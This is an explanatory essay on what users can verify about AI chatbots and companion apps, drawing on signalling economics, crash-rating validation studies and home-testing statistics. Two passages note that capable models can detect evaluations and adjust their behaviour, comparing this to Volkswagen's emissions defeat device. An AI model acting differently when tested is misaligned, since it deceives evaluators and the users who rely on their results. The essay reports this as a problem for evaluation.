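# What ordinary users can verify about the trustworthiness of an AI product

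## What would it take to verify that an AI product is trustworthy?

An AI product is an application that a company builds around an artificial-intelligence model and offers to the public, such as a chatbot, a voice assistant, or a companion app that plays the part of a friend or partner. People ask these products about symptoms, debts and quarrels at home, but almost no users can inspect the software or watch what the company does with their conversations. Buyers can see star ratings, the privacy summary in an app store, the developer's own safety documents, and perhaps a seal of approval. Each of these is a signal, meaning something buyers can observe that might carry information about something they can't.

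A given signal may not carry that information. Buyers of used cars and repairs faced the same difficulty long before chatbots existed, and much of the theory about it dates from the early 1970s.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A product's trustworthiness is how it actually behaves and handles data, while trust is what people believe about it. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a study of questionnaires about trust in AI, makes the same distinction between a system's actual trustworthiness and the trustworthiness a user perceives. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) uses "overtrust" for confidence that a system does not warrant and "undertrust" for the opposite error, which keeps people from using systems that would have served them well. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can and cannot do. In the TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild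 trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be "more trust in the trustworthy, but not in the untrustworthy". Simply increasing trust is a poor aim, in O'Neill's view, because the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff already had plenty of it.

Users judge whether an AI product is trustworthy from cues. In a model by Schlicker and colleagues, summarised in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a system provides cues such as accuracy figures, which users must notice and interpret. Some cues can sway users strongly despite having little to do with quality. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares a university's chatbot with ChatGPT, gives interface design as an example. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) calls these "prominent irrelevant trustworthiness cues".

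In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for low to high trustworthiness. Better labels raised people's trust, their intention to use the product and how much money they thought it was worth. Products without a label got about the same ratings as products with a middling one, which suggests that people assume moderate trustworthiness when they lack information. The experiment is good evidence that labels affect what people believe about a product, but it provides no evidence that a label is accurate. The same is true of any study that measures only whether a seal or a disclosure makes people more trusting.

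### The model and the product

The model, a very large mathematical function that the developer has tuned on examples, turns a user's words into a reply. Ordinary users seldom use the model on its own. The company behind the product writes standing instructions that may set the model's tone or rule out a topic, and the model receives them before the user's first message. The company usually also adds filters, which are separate programs that block some requests or replies. It chooses the default settings, such as whether the product remembers earlier chats, and decides how long to keep conversations and who may read them.

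A homework helper and a companion app can run on the same model and differ in nearly everything a parent would care about. Privacy is the clearest case because it depends almost entirely on the company, which stores the chats and decides whether to sell them.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that assessors almost everywhere test the model, although its effect on people also depends on the safeguards around it, who uses it and for what. The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council and advocates independent certification, but this point is hard to dispute. It adds that a test before release captures only one moment in a system's life, and that the most capable models can increasingly detect a test and adjust their behaviour. A buyer who reads that "the model" passed an evaluation therefore learns only how one part of the product behaved on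 one date, in a test it may have detected.

### Which properties show themselves in use

"Trustworthy" is also too broad a word to verify, and researchers disagree about what it means. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness, finds a tension between those who look for trustworthiness in transparency and those who look for it in reliable performance, whether or not anyone can see how the system works. A buyer does better to ask about safety properties, which are specific features that a product either has or lacks. Five groups of these properties cover most of what a user might care about.

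| Property | A statement that is true or false | What ordinary use reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The assistant gives correct health advice | Errors that the user can recognise, and no others |
| Conduct in dangerous conversations | The companion app steers a suicidal user towards help | Nothing, until such a conversation takes place |
| Privacy | The company does not share chats with advertisers | Almost nothing; any sharing happens out of sight |
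| Security | Outsiders cannot get at stored chats | Nothing, unless a breach occurs and becomes public |
| Handling of larger risks | The developer checks whether its models could help someone build a weapon, and acts on the answer | Nothing |

Economists have terms for what is in the right-hand column. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished "search qualities", which a buyer can determine by inspection before the purchase, such as the style of a dress, from "experience qualities", which the buyer cannot, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. He repeated both examples in *Advertising as Information* (1974). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Repairs are the paper's typical case. After a repair, a car's owner can tell that it runs again, but not whether it needed a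 new part or a turn of a screw.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) collects some evidence that sellers exploit this. One US government survey classified more than half of car repairs as unnecessary. A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family, though doctors' families may be healthier, so exploitation may not explain the whole gap. The paper also mentions the old advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot. The customer still can't diagnose an engine, but can now verify that the mechanic changed something and perhaps see whether the old part was worn.

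An AI product has all three kinds of quality. Users can inspect its price and the look of its interface before using it, and they can judge its speed, tone and general usefulness within a week or so. Most of the items in the table are credence qualities. Accuracy is partly an experience quality and partly a credence quality, because a nurse can judge the answer to a nursing question but the people who most need the answer can't. Conduct in a crisis is strictly speaking an experience quality, but a user would discover it only during the crisis. Most users will never see a failure that occurs in one conversation out of ten thousand.

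Nelson argued that buyers' main power over experience goods, whose quality they learn only through use, is to not buy again. That power keeps some advertising honest, but it doesn't make boasts informative. The claim that a stomach remedy is the "most soothing" on sale contains no information, because the maker of the least soothing remedy has the same reason to print it. "The safest assistant" is the same type of claim. Nelson did think that heavy advertising was itself a good sign, partly because brands that win repeat customers gain most from it. But that reasoning depends on customers finding out after the purchase whether the product was any good. They mostly don't find out how private or secure a product is, so neither a company's advertising budget nor its users' loyalty is much of a guide to those qualities.

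### Lemons and costly signals

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Its example is used cars, a "lemon" being American slang for a bad one. Suppose the quality of cars, *x*, is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price, *p*, and only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. For any price up to 2, the average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, and a car of that quality is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer, which is less than the price. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better cars stop selling and the average quality falls too. Above 2, every car is on offer, but the average one is worth only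 1.5 to a buyer, so no cars sell at any price.

Nothing so drastic has happened to chatbots. People can see for themselves that the products are useful, and many cost nothing to try. But the effect on incentives still applies. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a firm that pays for safety staff and adversarial testing can't charge more for the result if its competitors describe themselves in the same words, because buyers discount all such descriptions equally.

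Akerlof listed institutions that counteract this problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licensing. A brand name lets customers retaliate against a company that disappoints them, because they can stop buying from it. This doesn't work well for credence qualities, since customers can't retaliate for a failure they never discover.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when the seller of a good product can prove its quality, using workers as the sellers, employers as the buyers and education as the signal. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education doesn't raise anyone's output in this example, but a level *y* costs the weaker workers *y* and the better ones *y*/2. If employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a level *y\** and 1 to everyone else, reaching *y\** raises a worker's pay by 1. Weaker workers won't do it if *y\** is more than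 1, and better workers will if *y\**/2 is less than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and employers find their expectations confirmed. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

A signal separates good sellers from bad ones only if bad sellers find it harder to send. A statement on a company's website that it is committed to safety doesn't meet this condition, because every company can make one equally easily. An outside test that a bad product would fail does meet it, at least in principle, because the product's maker must either fix it or accept a published failure. Disclosing weaknesses, however, puts honest sellers at a disadvantage. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, a firm that documents its system's limitations reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and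 competitors, while a firm that says little avoids this exposure.

Spence noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some types of job and not for others. Likewise, a seal that companies with bad data practices find hard to get may be easy to get for an app that gives bad medical advice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to that year's economics prize, describes a second stable outcome of Spence's model. In it, employers don't expect education to indicate productivity, so they pay everyone according to average productivity and nobody has a reason to study. A sound safety mark that buyers don't recognise could go unused for the same reason.

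### How far a signal should move a belief

Real signals seldom sort perfectly. Some bad products carry the seal and some good ones lack it, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the correction. Suppose that 20% of products are bad, and that 60% of good products but only 30% of bad ones carry a certain seal. Out of 1,000 products, 800 are good and 480 of those have the seal; 200 are bad and 60 of those have it. A buyer who picks a product with the seal is choosing among 540, of which 60 are bad:

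$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{seal}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.06}{0.54} \approx 11\%$$

The seal is useful evidence, though about 11% of products with it are still bad, compared with 20% of all products. A missing seal is also informative, since 140 of the 460 products without one are bad, or about 30%.

How much a seal should change a buyer's estimate of the risk depends on how often good products carry it compared with bad ones. Suppose 20% of products are bad. If 60% of good products and 60% of bad ones carry the seal, a product with the seal still has a 20% chance of being bad, however official the seal looks. If bad makers are keener to get it, so that 60% of bad products and 30% of good ones carry it, that chance rises to a third. To lower the chance from 20% to 1%, good products would have to carry the seal about 25 times as often as bad ones.

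In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people behave in a market like this. Their 330 participants had 30 decisions to make, such as whether a loan application deserved approval or a hotel review was fake. They could decide alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones ("lemons") about 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons. By Bayes' rule, choosing a system with a high score cuts the risk of getting a lemon from 30% to 12.5% when three of the ten systems are lemons, but only from 90% to 75% when nine are.

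This imperfect signal helped participants avoid many lemons. The benefit was enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons on offer, though it shrank once lemons dominated. Participants without any scores used the AI too little when lemons were few and too much when they were common. Even participants who saw all the information handed only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right nine times out of ten. Choosing was also easier in the experiment than in real life, because a low score always meant a lemon and participants learned after every decision whether it had been correct. Someone choosing a companion app has neither advantage, and nobody can look up what share of bad companion apps carry a given seal.

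### Five questions to put to any signal

The true rates at which good and bad products show a given signal are unknown, so a buyer has to judge indirectly whether good products are more likely to show it. Five questions help with that judgment, and they apply equally well to a laboratory report and to popularity, which many users rely on.

1. What did the evaluator measure? The answer should name a property, and should make clear whether the evaluator tested the model or the product that people use, with its filters and default settings.
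2. Who did the measuring? If the only source is the maker, the signal is a self-declaration, a statement that nobody else has checked. An independent test is one that a body outside the maker's control designs, runs and publishes.
3. Who paid? Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that keeping doctors and pharmacies separate removes the profit from needless prescriptions. An evaluator whose income comes from the companies it evaluates has a comparable conflict of interest.
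4. Could the product have failed? If every applicant passes, good and bad products carry the signal equally often, and the buyer's estimate should stay where it was. The same is true if failures happen but never reach the public.
5. Has anyone compared the result with real outcomes? This is the question of validity, the degree to which a rating predicts the thing it stands for. Researchers have checked some car crash ratings against deaths and injuries on the road. Evaluations of AI, by the account of Papakonstantinou and colleagues, stop almost everywhere at what the model puts out under test, short of what then happens to the people who use it.

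## When have consumer product ratings tracked real safety?

Independent safety testing grew out of insurers' wish to avoid paying for fires. In 1893 William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer who worked for fire insurers, inspected the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. A year later he used insurers' money to open a small testing laboratory in the city. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark still appears on plugs and appliances. The insurers wanted accurate results because they would have to pay for the fire if UL passed a dangerous lamp. Over time manufacturers' fees replaced the insurers' money, and UL began visiting factories unannounced to check that the goods on the production line matched the sample it had tested.

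Former staff of an older testing group founded Consumers Union in 1936. Its money came from readers, who paid for its magazine, now called *Consumer Reports*, which accepted no advertising. Its staff bought products anonymously in ordinary shops so that manufacturers couldn't send in specially prepared ones, and it forbade companies to quote its ratings in their advertisements. These rules guard against bias, but they can't ensure that a test measures the right thing. Only a comparison with later injuries can show whether it does, and such comparisons seem to be rare outside the car industry.

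The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has published crash-test ratings since 1995, according to Consumer Reports. Car insurers fund it, so it has much the same incentive as UL's first backers.

### Side-impact ratings and deaths on the road

IIHS began rating protection in side crashes in 2003. In its test, a 1,500 kg barrier as high as an SUV's front end hits the driver's side at 31 mph (50 km/h). Dummies the size of a small woman sit in the driver's seat and behind it. IIHS looks at the forces on the dummies, whether their heads hit anything and how far the side of the car caves in, and combines these into a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

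Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes*, compared the ratings with American crashes from 2000 to 2009. They divided the number of drivers killed, taken from a federal census of fatal crashes, by the number involved in left-side crashes, estimated from a federal sample of police reports. This gives the risk of death once a crash has happened. Deaths per registered car would be less useful because it also reflects anything that prevents crashes.

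The study covered only vehicles with side airbags for the head and torso as standard equipment, so the presence of these airbags could not explain any link between ratings and real safety. The police sample contained little information about passengers, so Teoh and Lund recalculated each rating without the rear crash-test dummy.

| Rating for driver protection | Driver deaths | Drivers in left-side crashes (estimate) | Deaths per 100,000 drivers |
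|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 163,657 | 92 |
| Acceptable | 44 | 32,390 | 136 |
| Marginal | 99 | 52,072 | 190 |
| Poor | 64 | 18,433 | 347 |

Who drives a vehicle and how much it weighs can also affect the risk of death, so Teoh and Lund adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. They found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 70% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 64% for vehicles rated acceptable and 49% for those rated marginal.

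This is a large effect, and the death rate falls with every step up in the rating. The published ratings, which include the rear dummy, tracked deaths slightly less well. Under them, drivers of marginal vehicles died a little less often than drivers of acceptable ones (126 against 135 per 100,000), so buyers could rely on the difference between good and poor but not on every step in between. The analysis also didn't control for model year, and poor-rated cars may have been older designs with other weaknesses. If so, the 70% overstates what the side structure itself contributed.

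Good-rated vehicles also had lower death rates in other types of crash. Teoh and Lund attribute this to stronger passenger compartments, which help in any collision. Another possible explanation is that careful drivers buy well-rated cars. The per-crash figures are evidence against that being the full explanation, because they exclude the crashes that careful drivers avoid. But careful drivers may also have milder crashes, which would lower their death rate per crash.

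Teoh and Lund both worked for IIHS, which had an obvious interest in finding that its ratings tracked real safety. However, the data on deaths and crashes came from government records, which other researchers can use to check the result.

### What happens when every car passes

Only 17% of the vehicles IIHS tested in 2003 earned a good rating for side-crash protection. By 2007 more than half did, and in 2010 every one did. This was a success for road safety, but once every new car earned the same rating, buyers could no longer use it to choose between them.

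When almost every model does well on a test, IIHS usually adds a harder one. By 2012, almost every model had a good rating in the moderate-overlap frontal test, which involves 40% of the car's width. That year IIHS introduced the small-overlap frontal test, in which a quarter of the width strikes a rigid barrier at 40 mph, as when a front corner hits a tree. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of vehicles rated good in the new test were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% reduction was not statistically significant.

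The effect is probably smaller partly because the study counted deaths in all frontal crashes, many of which don't resemble the test. Nearly all the poor-rated cars had also passed the older test, so they were already decent by earlier standards. A buyer who assumes "good" means the same thing in both tests will overestimate the newer rating. The choice between acceptable and good hardly matters here, at least for the risk of death.

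### Studies of Euro NCAP and the US government's stars

Euro NCAP, a European programme that awards stars for crash safety, has tested cars since the late 1990s. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, checked its early ratings with a neat method. When two cars collide, both are in the same crash, so each can serve as a yardstick for the other. For a group of cars with the same rating, the relative risk is

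$$R = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{x_1 + x_3}$$

where *x*₁ is the number of crashes that injured both drivers, *x*₂ the number that injured only the driver of the rated car, and *x*₃ the number that injured only the other driver. In Swedish police records of severe and fatal injuries, the figures for two-star cars were 55, 80 and 91, which gives 135/146, or 0.92. For three-star cars they were 68, 59 and 140, which gives 127/208, or 0.61.

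Lie and Tingvall concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. Some of that advantage comes from weight, because the three-star cars were heavier than average and heavier cars fare better in a collision. With the effect of weight removed entirely, as in a barrier test, the figures for two and three stars are 0.89 and 0.75. There was no clear difference in minor injuries.

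They also warned that their result did not prove that the stars predict safety, especially not for a single model. Manufacturers that take safety seriously tend to do well in the test anyway, so the stars could track safety on average even if a car designed purely for the test performed badly on the road. The numbers were also small, with only 20 deaths among drivers of rated cars.

A later Swedish study used more data, from some 200,000 two-car crashes. *Developments in car crash safety*, a 2019 conference paper by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, found that the risk of a fatal injury was 40% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, give or take 16 percentage points. The risk of a serious or fatal injury was 22% lower. Five-star cars are often newer, and cars became much safer over the same decades, so what the ratings measure may not explain the whole difference.

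These researchers were outside IIHS, but at least one had ties to the programme being evaluated. Lie worked at the Swedish National Road Administration, one of Euro NCAP's first members. University researchers with no such connection have found weaker effects. In *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity*, Fu and Lee (2022) examined the US government's five-star ratings using 7,381 two-car crashes in Maryland. Higher ratings were associated with a lower risk of severe injury for most men. For women, the average reduction was only about 5%, and it varied so much between individuals that Fu and Lee judged the overall and frontal stars a poor guide for women. They cite earlier researchers who attributed such differences to crash dummies modelled on men. More than 90% of the vehicles had four or five stars, so the study had few low-rated vehicles for comparison,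 and the ratings do little to help buyers choose.

### Improvements that stop where the test stops

Car makers know which tests their products will face. For the first years of the small-overlap test, IIHS struck only the driver's side, on the reasonable ground that every car on the road has a driver but not always a passenger. In 2016 its engineers crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports one good result, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

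The poor performer was the Toyota RAV4, whose door opened during the crash. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches (33 cm) further into its cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's side. Once engineers had removed the bumper covers, they could see that the two sides of the RAV4 differed, as did those of the Nissan Rogue. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides, but the barrier still went much further in on the passenger side, perhaps because their makers had used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side, which no buyer could have found out in a showroom.

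IIHS also ran the older moderate-overlap test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did well. Its engineers had expected this, because countries that drive on the left run that test on the opposite side of the car, and manufacturers sell the same models there. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test, so manufacturers had less reason to strengthen both sides for it. The small-overlap rating reflected real protection for the driver, but buyers who assumed it applied to the whole car were wrong about the passenger seat. By 2025, according to Consumer Reports, IIHS required good results on both sides for its Top Safety Pick award.

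The evidence is less certain for the back seat. Raneses and Pressley (2015), in *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers*, found no link between IIHS side ratings and deaths among rear-seated adults on the side of the impact. In good-rated vehicles, 44 of 76 such passengers died, compared with 33 of 60 in poor-rated vehicles. But only 172 passengers were in rated vehicles, and the database included only crashes in which somebody died. The study would have missed part of any benefit, because crashes that everyone survived were left out. It is weak evidence that the ratings fail in the back seat, but the studies of drivers don't show that they work there either. The updated moderate-overlap test includes a rear dummy, and two of the seven electric vehicles that IIHS (2025) tested had trouble protecting it.

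### Products that recognise the test, and testers who err

Volkswagen passed emissions tests without making its cars cleaner on the road, whereas a manufacturer that strengthens only one side of a car still makes that side safer. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected the official emissions test in nearly half a million diesel cars. The software used signs such as the steering wheel hardly moving, as happens when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory, and switched the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

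Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, found the discrepancy by loading portable equipment into cars and measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Buying cars anonymously from a dealer for laboratory tests wouldn't have helped, because every car had the software. Evaluators of AI have a similar problem with models that detect tests.

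Testers can also make mistakes. In January 2007 *Consumer Reports* announced that most of the infant car seats it tested performed badly, some disastrously, in crashes at 35 to 38 mph. An outside laboratory had run the side-impact tests. *Consumer Reports* withdrew the article within two weeks, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, found that those tests had simulated a crash at more than 70 mph. When the agency repeated the tests at the intended speed, the seats stayed attached to their bases.

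*Consumer Reports* was independent of advertisers and had no reason to mislead parents, but it still ran the test at the wrong speed. The error came to light quickly because a second organisation had both the equipment and a reason to repeat the test.

### Rating cars that partly drive themselves

In 2024 IIHS extended its method to automated systems. Partial driving automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise, steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises. The danger is that the driver stops paying attention, so the ratings in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) cover the safeguards around the automation rather than how well it drives.

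Engineers tried to misuse each system by covering the camera that watches the driver, looking away from the road, taking their hands off the wheel, or holding a phone-sized foam block. A system should respond to inattention with two kinds of warning within 10 seconds, and add a third kind or begin an emergency slowdown within 20 seconds. It should also not work when the driver isn't wearing a seat belt or has switched off automatic emergency braking.

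Of the 14 systems, only Lexus Teammate was rated acceptable, while two were marginal and 11 were poor. Teammate began its warnings after four seconds and started to slow the car after 16. No system met every requirement for monitoring the driver. The ratings clearly separate products, and at least one system did well in each category, so the standard was achievable.

The ratings also went out of date quickly. IIHS noted at the time that manufacturers were already changing their systems through software updates, and that the two Tesla systems ran software that predated a December 2023 recall. IIHS's ratings page still lists the same 14 systems, with a 2023 version of Tesla's software. IIHS's main award doesn't cover these safeguards. Its criteria, given in *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), cover crash tests, headlights and systems that prevent frontal crashes.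 The Tesla Model Y won the award in September 2026 with good ratings in every category.

It isn't clear that better safeguards lead to fewer crashes. The nearest evidence concerns whether partial automation itself prevents crashes, and it shows how easily a comparison of real outcomes can mislead. IIHS (2024) reported that Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and collision warning had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without those features, and that Rogues that also had partial automation had 62% fewer. Better headlights, which were more common on the cars with automation, may explain the extra reduction. That reduction was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the automation, and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark.

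IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience and not a safety feature. Its head of vehicle research, Jessica Jermakian, said in June 2026 in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology." An opinion piece, The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Praises Automatic Rear Braking While Condemning Partially Automated Driving*, speculates that the motive is financial, because insurers would rather blame a crash on the driver than argue about software. Insurers' interests do match buyers' more closely on some questions than on others.

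IIHS has since published a result that favours full automation. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, the taxis had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they had 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles.

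The public can use this evidence about an AI product's outcomes, but it took an unusual amount of work to obtain. US law requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not how many miles the vehicles travel. Waymo voluntarily provides its mileage. Its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates. The researchers also had to read descriptions of 736 crashes and judge which ones an ordinary driver would have reported. They consider reviewing crashes this way unsustainable as the fleets grow.

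### When a rating deserves reliance

The side-impact rating has the strongest evidence behind it, helped by the available crash data. Police record fatal crashes independently of the manufacturer, and the federal census of those crashes includes each car's identification number, which researchers can use to find the exact model and its rating. They can also estimate how many people crashed and survived. To prove its validity, an AI rating would likewise need a count of how many people used the product and a count of harms that the company doesn't control. Death certificates don't provide that count of harms because they don't record which chatbot someone had been talking to.

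The test must also resemble the harm it is meant to predict. IIHS built its barrier to the height of an SUV because SUVs and pickups are especially deadly when they hit the side of a car, and it chose small dummies because women suffer more serious head injuries in side crashes. Even so, the good evidence covers only drivers in left-side crashes. Claims about the passenger side, the back seat or other types of crash need separate evidence.

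A rating stays informative only if evaluators make the test harder once every product passes, and vary it enough that manufacturers can't design products specifically to pass it or detect it. Evaluators who are independent of the manufacturer have one less reason to hide failures. But the car-seat case suggests that a second organisation also needs to be able to repeat the test, because an honest evaluator can still make a serious mistake.

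Stability may be the hardest condition for AI products to meet. A car built in 2005 still had the same door pillars in 2009, so researchers could wait until there had been enough deaths to analyse. The first study of the side ratings came out eight years after the programme began, and the small-overlap study took eleven. A company can change a chatbot's model, instructions and filters in an afternoon, and few versions last long enough for anyone to collect data on outcomes. Researchers might still be able to validate a test by repeating it on each version and checking over several years whether versions that scored better did less harm. A new version's score would then be informative from the day of release, provided the test had not changed too much in the meantime.

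## What can users check for themselves?

Anyone can test a chatbot at home. One advantage over a published rating is that a home test covers the version in use today, including its filters and settings. The main weaknesses are that a person can make only a few tries and can't see what happens on the company's servers.

### Asking, repeating and rewording

Users can test a product with questions that resemble their real ones but have answers they can look up, such as the maximum dose on a medicine's leaflet. This is better than the more obvious test of asking about something they already know. A wrong answer on that test shows that the product will state a falsehood in the same confident tone as a fact, but a right answer is weaker evidence. Well-known facts appear many times in the text that a model learned from, and users mostly want help with less well-known things.

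Users can ask the same question again in a new chat to see how much the answer varies, since chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. If two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. Matching answers could still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

Users can reword a question to check whether the answer depends on the phrasing. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested the server model behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's phones and computers. When they gave it a personality questionnaire that approaches each trait from opposite directions, it tended to agree with everything, including that it preferred working in a group and that it preferred working alone. When they made it choose between identical résumés under different names, it always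 picked the first one.

Users can run both tests themselves. They can ask "Is this safe?" in one chat and "Is this dangerous?" in another, or list the same options in reverse order. If the answer changes with the wording or order, it isn't very reliable, even if it agrees with the user.

Opening the sources a chatbot cites is worthwhile because a link may be dead, or the page may not contain the claim. If the page is reliable and supports the claim, the user has verified that claim. The check can't reveal what the answer left out, such as a drug interaction described only on another page.

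### What twenty clean tries establish

Suppose a user makes *n* tries and sees no failures. If the product fails at a rate *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 20 tries, the shortcut gives 15% and the exact formula gives 14%. This means a chatbot that gives a bad answer one time in seven has about a 5% chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake.

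| Tries without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 14% | 98% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Few people will type in 3,000 questions. But a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 matters for a popular product, because a million conversations a day would include about a thousand failures.

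One failure can be more conclusive than a series of tests with no failures. If a company says its app never encourages self-harm, a single counterexample disproves the claim. But one failure is a poor guide to how often the app fails, since one in 20 tries is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

The formula also assumes that tries are independent, and tries within one chat aren't. The product normally sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one, so a cautious first answer makes a cautious second one more likely. Survey researchers adjust for this kind of clustering by counting *n* results from one cluster, with a correlation of *ρ* between them, as about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 questions in one chat count as about two independent tries, and two tries without a failure can't rule out even a 75% failure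 rate.

Nobody knows the true correlation between tries for a given chatbot, so it makes sense to start a new chat for every try and switch off any memory feature. Even then, the bound applies only to questions like the ones the user asked, so twenty good answers about cooking are no evidence that the chatbot will answer questions about medicines well.

### Long conversations, old accounts and new versions

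Some of the worst failures happen in long conversations, so users can't find them by testing short, new chats. After hundreds of messages, the company's safety instructions are a small part of the text the model receives. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Each long test takes hours, so a user can run only a few.

Account history causes a similar problem. Many products store details from earlier chats and supply them to the model later, so a year-old account may get different answers than a new one does. A parent who tries out a chatbot on an adult account hasn't tested what a child would see.

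Parents can do better by linking a child's account, or a spare one, and trying the controls on it. Some controls are easy to check. If a parent blocks the app after 9 p.m. and it opens at 9.05, the control doesn't work. A content filter may fail only occasionally, so the 3/*n* rule applies to it. Alerts about a child in distress are harder still to test, and companies and testers disagree about whether staged conversations are a fair test. None of these tests covers a second account the child secretly opens.

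Finally, an update can make all earlier checks obsolete, so users can keep a short list of questions and repeat it from time to time. Dittmar and colleagues reran selected requests to Apple's server model between December 2025 and early March 2026. They got the same results and concluded that the model had not changed, although Apple and Google had announced a new one in January. This method is less conclusive for a chatbot whose answers vary anyway, because one different answer may be chance.

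### What a setting shows

A settings page shows what the company offers and what the user has chosen. Many chatbots have a switch that controls whether the company trains future models on the user's chats. The user can see that the switch is off but can't see whether the company complies, because that depends on what happens on its servers.

Even a company that honors a user's opt-out may do less than the user expects. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) review earlier research on such misunderstandings in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*. Opting out or deleting a chat doesn't remove what the model has already learned from the user's conversations, though people often assume it does. Reliably removing information from a trained model is an unsolved problem. Some people also overlook the staff who review conversations for safety,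 or wrongly assume that the American medical privacy law covers ChatGPT when they use it for their mental health. Reading the settings and the policy carefully is worthwhile because it can correct these mistakes, even though it can't prove that the company complies.

Specialists can sometimes catch a mismatch between a policy and an app. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (Wairimu and Iwaya, 2025) examined the unpacked code of 16 Android apps. One app's privacy policy named only Google Play services and the payment company Stripe, but its code contained 15 third-party trackers, which are components that can report on users to other firms. Another app's policy declared Google Analytics, but the analysis found no sign of it. A tracker's presence doesn't prove that it sent anything, but the first policy was clearly incomplete.

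Users can repeat part of that study without special tools. Phones list the permissions each app requests, and four of the apps requested camera access without giving a reason in their privacy policies. Two apps had no publicly accessible privacy policy. A user could have found either problem in a few minutes. But even the specialists examined only the apps and their network traffic, not what the companies did with the data afterwards.

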